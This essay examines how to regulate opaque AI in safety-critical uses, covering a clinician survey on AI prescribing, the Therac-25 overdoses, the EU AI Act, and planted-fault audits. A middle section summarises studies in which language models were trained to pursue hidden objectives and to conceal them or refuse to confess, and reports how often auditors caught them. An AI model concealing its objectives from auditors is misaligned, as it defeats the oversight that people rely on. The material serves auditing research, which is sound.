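In June 2026, LaRocco and colleagues published a survey of 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians. Few wanted AI to prescribe without a clinician's approval. The most popular use was refilling low-risk drugs for patients without complicated conditions, which 23.5% supported. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and refills of high-risk drugs.

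Respondents were more interested in an AI that halts and passes a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level, and 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without this safeguard. They also wanted the confidence to be calibrated, meaning that when the system is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. They rated safety relative to an AI that never refers cases, giving a calibrated system an average of 3.71 out of 5 and an uncalibrated one 2.06. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the confidence level for referral.

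Such a threshold can protect patients without anyone diagnosing the system's errors, but calibration is also an average. A system that renews 1,000 prescriptions with 99% confidence and gets ten wrong is perfectly calibrated. But if all ten errors are among the 20 patients with recent kidney disease, the system is wrong for half of those patients while reporting the same 99% confidence for them as for everyone else. LaRocco and colleagues also note that language models tend to be overconfident, so a developer could not simply use a model's own estimate.

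The clinicians wanted different information depending on why the system was unsure:

| Reason for referring the case | Show competing options | Show no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports several treatments | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| The system has seen few similar patients | 36.9% | 46.9% |

This distinction is sensible. A list of options is useful when doctors disagree, but when a system has little data on such patients, its suggestion may only mislead a tired doctor.

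On liability, the researchers described four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed, and asked respondents to rate each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. On average, respondents held organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than individuals in every case. Clinicians accepted more responsibility when they had seen the AI's confidence level and approved the prescription.

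LaRocco and colleagues take this as support for requiring systems to show their reasoning for each decision, but the evidence is thin. In those cases the clinician had also reviewed and approved the prescription, which is reason enough to share the blame, and the AI reported its confidence, not its reasons. The researchers acknowledge testing this requirement only indirectly. One respondent wrote that "black boxes with no visible rationale should not be prescribing meds", but the survey did not measure how many agreed.

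The sample is also limited, since most respondents came from one university-affiliated hospital system and people with strong objections may have been more likely to reply. With 136 respondents, the 67.4% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The opposition to unsupervised prescribing is too large for these problems to explain, at least among clinicians like these. But the survey measured what they would accept, not which safeguards would prevent the most harm.

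### The Therac-25

The best-known failure of medical software happened long before hospitals used neural networks. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents.

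The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it hit the patient directly. Earlier models had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software.

In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped during a treatment and displayed that it had given no dose. The operator told it to proceed several times, and each time it stopped again. The patient had probably received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. Engineers at AECL, the manufacturer, could not reproduce the failure. They suspected that a switch reporting the turntable's position had briefly failed, so they redesigned that part of the machine. AECL then announced that safety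 had improved by a factor of at least 100,000 and told hospitals they could return to normal procedures.

The overdoses continued. In March 1986, a machine in Tyler, Texas, which had treated more than 500 patients, burned a man who later died. AECL's engineers again failed to reproduce the problem, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

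This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error at will. It appeared only when she typed quickly. If she selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software missed the correction. AECL's engineers had not triggered the error because they typed too slowly.

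The machine was still unsafe after that fault was found. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received a fatal overdose because of a different fault. A software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and each time, the software skipped a check on the turntable. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could turn on the beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

The case strongly supports one part of the repair argument. AECL put a dangerous machine back into use after guessing that the switch was at fault. The switch was probably not the cause, so AECL's calculation of the improvement was worthless. A good record was no substitute for a diagnosis either, since 500 patients without an accident would rule out only a failure rate above about 0.6%.

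People had written every line of the Therac-25's software, so its accidents do not show that opaque systems are uniquely dangerous. AECL could read the code at any time, yet it missed both faults. Hager found the first one by experiment, without reading the code, and engineers can investigate a neural network in the same way. But once AECL knew where to look, its engineers could see from the code why the error occurred and how to remove it. With a neural network, they would have had to retrain it and test whether the error came back.

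The Therac-20, an earlier model, contained the same typing fault. When the fault occurred, separate hardware shut off the beam and blew a fuse, which inconvenienced operators but harmed nobody. AECL added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25 in 1987.

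## What could a testable standard require?

The Therac-25 would have satisfied a rule that medical software "must be interpretable", because AECL's engineers could read every line of its code. They still failed twice to reproduce an overdose. The rule doesn't specify who must understand the system, in how much depth, how soon after a failure, or how an inspector would check. AECL could have failed a rule that specified these things. For instance, regulators might have let hospitals use the machine only if an outside physicist, given a machine and its code, could find the cause of a reported overdose within 30 days.

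Whether a system passes can depend on the audience. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) points out that a model may be explainable to one community and not to another. He also argues that nobody can formalise understanding, so the only evidence of it is a person's own sense of having understood. But that sense is a poor measure. People rated their own understanding much lower once they had to explain how judges and radiologists decide. An inspector can instead ask people to use an explanation, for example to predict the system's next output or name a situation in which it will fail again.

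### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 leaves most of these details open. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which either serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, or are products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Under the current text of Article 13 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*, makers must design a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limits and any known circumstances that create risks. They must describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a maker whose system has no such ability could argue that there is nothing to describe.

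The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to enable the people who oversee a system in use to interpret its output correctly, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". An inspector can quickly test a stop button, but correct interpretation is harder to test because the Act doesn't say what share of a system's errors overseers have to catch. Clinicians with heatmaps still followed a biased AI's advice, so giving overseers the freedom to disagree is not enough.

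Article 86 is for people affected by a decision, and it covers most kinds of Annex III system. It applies when a deployer relies on such a system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for the deployer and does not require anyone to check that the explanation is true.

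In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for official guidelines, warning that the right to explanation could become a formality without them. It proposes that an explanation should let people see whether they have grounds for a complaint, and that a deployer who refuses to give an explanation should have to say why within a short, fixed time. BEUC draws on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a woman whom an algorithm had rated too unreliable for a phone contract. The company cited trade secrets, but the court held that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible account of how it had profiled her. BEUC's test is better than "meaningful", since a third party could judge whether an explanation would support a complaint. But someone given a false explanation might wrongly conclude that they had nothing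 to complain about.

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies Articles 13 and 14 to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays to technical standards and to the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, was not postponed, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. The right therefore seems to exist already. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until somebody settles whether the right applies before those rules do, a rejected job applicant cannot be sure of having it.

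Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This could discourage repairs. A maker that finds a fault in an old network might add a warning to the manual instead of redesigning the network, because a redesign could require it to meet every requirement for high-risk systems.

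Technical standards could supply the missing tests. The European Commission has requested standards on subjects including transparency, human oversight and logging, according to its *General FAQ*. Regulators will presume that makers who follow an approved standard comply with the Act. A draft on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, listed the part on transparency and oversight in its catalogue as a new project in March (*prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*, 2026).

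Even with good standards, the three articles would not apply directly to the car that braked late, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft almost entirely to their own safety laws. An AI that detects tumours or renews prescriptions would probably count as a medical device, so Articles 13 and 14 would cover it from August 2028. Article 86 probably would not, because neither use appears in Annex III.

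### Graded transparency and a recorder for robots

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, deals with the problem of audience by setting separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The levels run from 0, no transparency, to 5. For users they are roughly these:

| Level | What the user gets |
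|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the system behaves, with examples |
| 2 | Interactive training, such as a simulation |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did |
| 4 | An answer, on request, to what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user |

An inspector can check whether each of these exists, but that doesn't establish whether the explanations are true, so a false one could pass at level 3. Level 4 is easier to verify. If the car's answer is that it would brake for a cyclist with a trailer, the inspector can stage that scene and watch. Under the standard, makers, buyers or regulators decide which level a given system needs.

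In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield, who led work on the standard, and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. It would keep a time-stamped log of what the robot sensed, what it did and, where possible, why. Unlike a typical crash recorder, an ethical black box in the late-braking car would show that the cyclist was missing from the car's list of objects. A robot that follows written rules can easily record why it acted, but a network has no stored reason to log. Its maker could add a post-hoc explanation, which investigators would have to test like any other.

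No major regulator appears to have made either proposal compulsory. Most of the published experience comes from research. The British RoboTIPS project, which included Winfield and Jirotka, drafted an open standard for recorders in social robots and staged mock accidents for people to investigate. EASA's proposed recording rules for aircraft are probably the closest equivalent from a regulator.

A staged accident tests a recorder better than a list of what it stores does, because it shows whether someone can find the cause from the record. Staged accidents can also test a whole system in this way.

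### Planting a fault for auditors to find

A regulator could measure diagnosability by having someone plant a fault in a copy of a system and asking independent auditors to find it. For the car, engineers would remove every bicycle trailer from the training images, retrain the network and record a simulated collision. The auditors would get the recording, a simulator and ten working days. Their answer would count only if removing the feature they named made the car stop in time in new scenes as well.

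This standard specifies an audience, a depth, a time limit and a test. It also produces a success rate, although not a very precise one. If auditors trace 18 of 20 planted faults, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 72%.

Researchers at Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit 52 invented biases in the software that graded its answers, such as higher scores for recipes that included chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

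The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but three teams is a small sample. If each such team had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty. The same people also can't repeat the contest, because they now know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in versions of an open model. They used two methods to train each behaviour and another two to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

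| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

These rates are generous, since the auditor could name ten behaviours and succeeded if any one was right. An engineer given ten suspected causes, only one of them correct, would still have a lot of work to do to find it.

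Tools that look inside the model never did as well overall as the best tools that only work with its inputs and outputs. In one case, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful investigations from one to eight out of 16, but two external tools reached 15. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, where the team without access to the weights failed. One possible reason is that the winning teams in 2025 also had the training data, which the AI auditor lacked. If so, a regulator should ask for the data as well as the weights.

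The auditor's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time. A company that planted its own test faults could therefore make its system look more than twice as diagnosable by choosing the method that is easier for the auditor, so somebody else should plant them.

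Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and a stronger auditor would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may rely less on specially designed tools. But they warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be spread throughout it.

Software engineers have long planted faults to estimate how many natural ones remain, but the estimate assumes that both kinds are equally easy to find. Suppose auditors find 18 of 20 planted faults in a car's software, along with nine natural ones. If the assumption holds, the nine are 90% of the natural faults, so about one remains. If auditors find only 30% of natural faults, the same test result means there were 30 to begin with and 21 remain.

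Auditors in these tests also know there is a fault to find, and the people planting faults can include only kinds they have thought of. The tests are therefore better at identifying systems that can't be diagnosed than at confirming that a system can be. If independent auditors can't trace a planted fault, they are unlikely to trace one that nobody knows about.

### Three ways to write the rule

Planted-fault tests and recorders can show how diagnosable a system is, but regulators still have to decide what follows from a poor result. They could ban the use of a system for dangerous work unless outside auditors can trace its serious failures. They could require more diagnosability as the possible harm increases. Or they could let makers offer substitutes for diagnosis, such as trials, limits on use and independent safeguards.

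A flat ban on systems whose decisions cannot be diagnosed is the easiest standard to understand and the hardest to evade by argument. The strongest objection is that it would keep out systems that are safer than the people they replace, as in Hinton's example of the surgeon. It would also give makers a powerful reason to produce plausible but false explanations, because they could not sell a product without one. A company could do this without lying, by trying five post-hoc explanation methods and submitting the one whose heatmaps look most sensible.

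Fines for false explanations help only if someone can tell that the explanations are false. Under the 2026 changes, the EU's AI Office can order companies to explain the AI systems it supervises and can fine them for misleading answers. An inspector could test a company's explanation method by planting a fault. For example, she could secretly train a copy of a lending model to rely on applicants' age, then apply the method to that copy. If the method reports income as the main reason for the copy's decisions, she should reject the method, even if its explanations of the real model are convincing. Passing this test would not prove that the method works on faults that nobody planted.

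A standard could require more diagnosis as the potential harm rises, which would spare film recommenders and focus scrutiny on uses where people could die. Aviation already varies the evidence it requires in this way. But the severity of a failure does not determine whether diagnosis is the best protection against it. A battery fire can destroy an aircraft, so this rule would have required the deepest diagnosis of the Boeing 787's batteries, yet a steel box contained the next failure without a diagnosis. The rule would also require the most diagnosis of large networks in dangerous jobs, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Makers would argue for a lower harm category, usually before anyone had seen how their systems fail.

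A standard that accepts either diagnosis or substitute evidence would have allowed the steel box. EASA's risk mitigation follows similar reasoning, although EASA does not accept it for the most critical components. The danger is that makers would always pick the cheapest substitute. A trial misses rare failures, a limit on use works only if somebody enforces it, and a backup may fail in the same situations as the main system. A maker could fill a long safety case with three weak substitutes and still not rule out the failure that matters. Regulators would have to require that each substitute address a specific failure and be retested whenever the software changed. Enforcing this would take more judgement than enforcing a ban, which would give companies with good lawyers more room to dispute decisions.

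### A car, a tumour detector and a prescriber

Suppose that nobody has yet traced the car's late braking to trailers, that the tumour detector is an opaque network whose misses engineers can only partly explain, and that a language model decides which prescriptions to renew. The three rules would probably give these results:

| System | Flat ban | Requirement that rises with harm | Diagnosis or substitutes |
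|---|---|---|---|
| Late-braking car | Off the road | Off public streets | Allowed at low speed with a separate brake |
| Tumour detector with a radiologist | Not allowed | Depends on how well the radiologist catches its errors | Allowed if trials support it |
| AI that renews prescriptions alone | Not allowed | Perhaps low-risk drugs only | A doctor approves each renewal until there is enough evidence |

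The flat ban and the rising requirement lead to the same result for the car, because a collision with a cyclist can kill, though the rising requirement might still allow the car to run at walking pace on a closed site. If substitutes were allowed, the operator could cap the car's speed at 30 km/h and fit the radar brake. The operator would have to test the brake with many kinds of road user, because it does not yet know that trailers cause the problem. This arrangement is acceptable only if the restrictions stay in place until there is good evidence for lifting them. Waymo, for example, returned to freeways after about five weeks, and its cars entered closed lanes again.

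A flat ban would do the most damage in the case of the tumour detector. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help screen for breast cancer found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. At those rates, a ban would mean about 140 fewer cancers found per 100,000 women screened, although some of those cancers might never have caused harm. The trial tested radiologists and AI together, as a hospital would use them.

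Under the rising requirement, the detector's category depends heavily on whether the radiologist catches its errors. A regulator could test this by including scans with deliberately wrong AI results in a test session. If radiologists corrected nearly all of the wrong results, the regulator could place the detector in a lower category. If they mostly followed the AI, as clinicians did with biased advice on chest X-rays, the regulator should treat the detector as though it worked alone.

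The prescriber works alone. A flat ban would exclude the language model but might allow a program that made the same decisions with fixed rules. A requirement that rises with the potential harm could treat drugs differently. Mistakenly renewing a mild skin cream rarely does much harm, but lithium can poison a patient whose kidneys have started to fail.

If the standard allowed substitutes, a separate program could block any lithium renewal without a recent kidney test, even if the language model approved it. This would guard against one known danger. Other serious errors could be too rare to appear even in thousands of renewals, so the regulator would have good reason to start with low-risk drugs and have doctors keep reviewing a sample.
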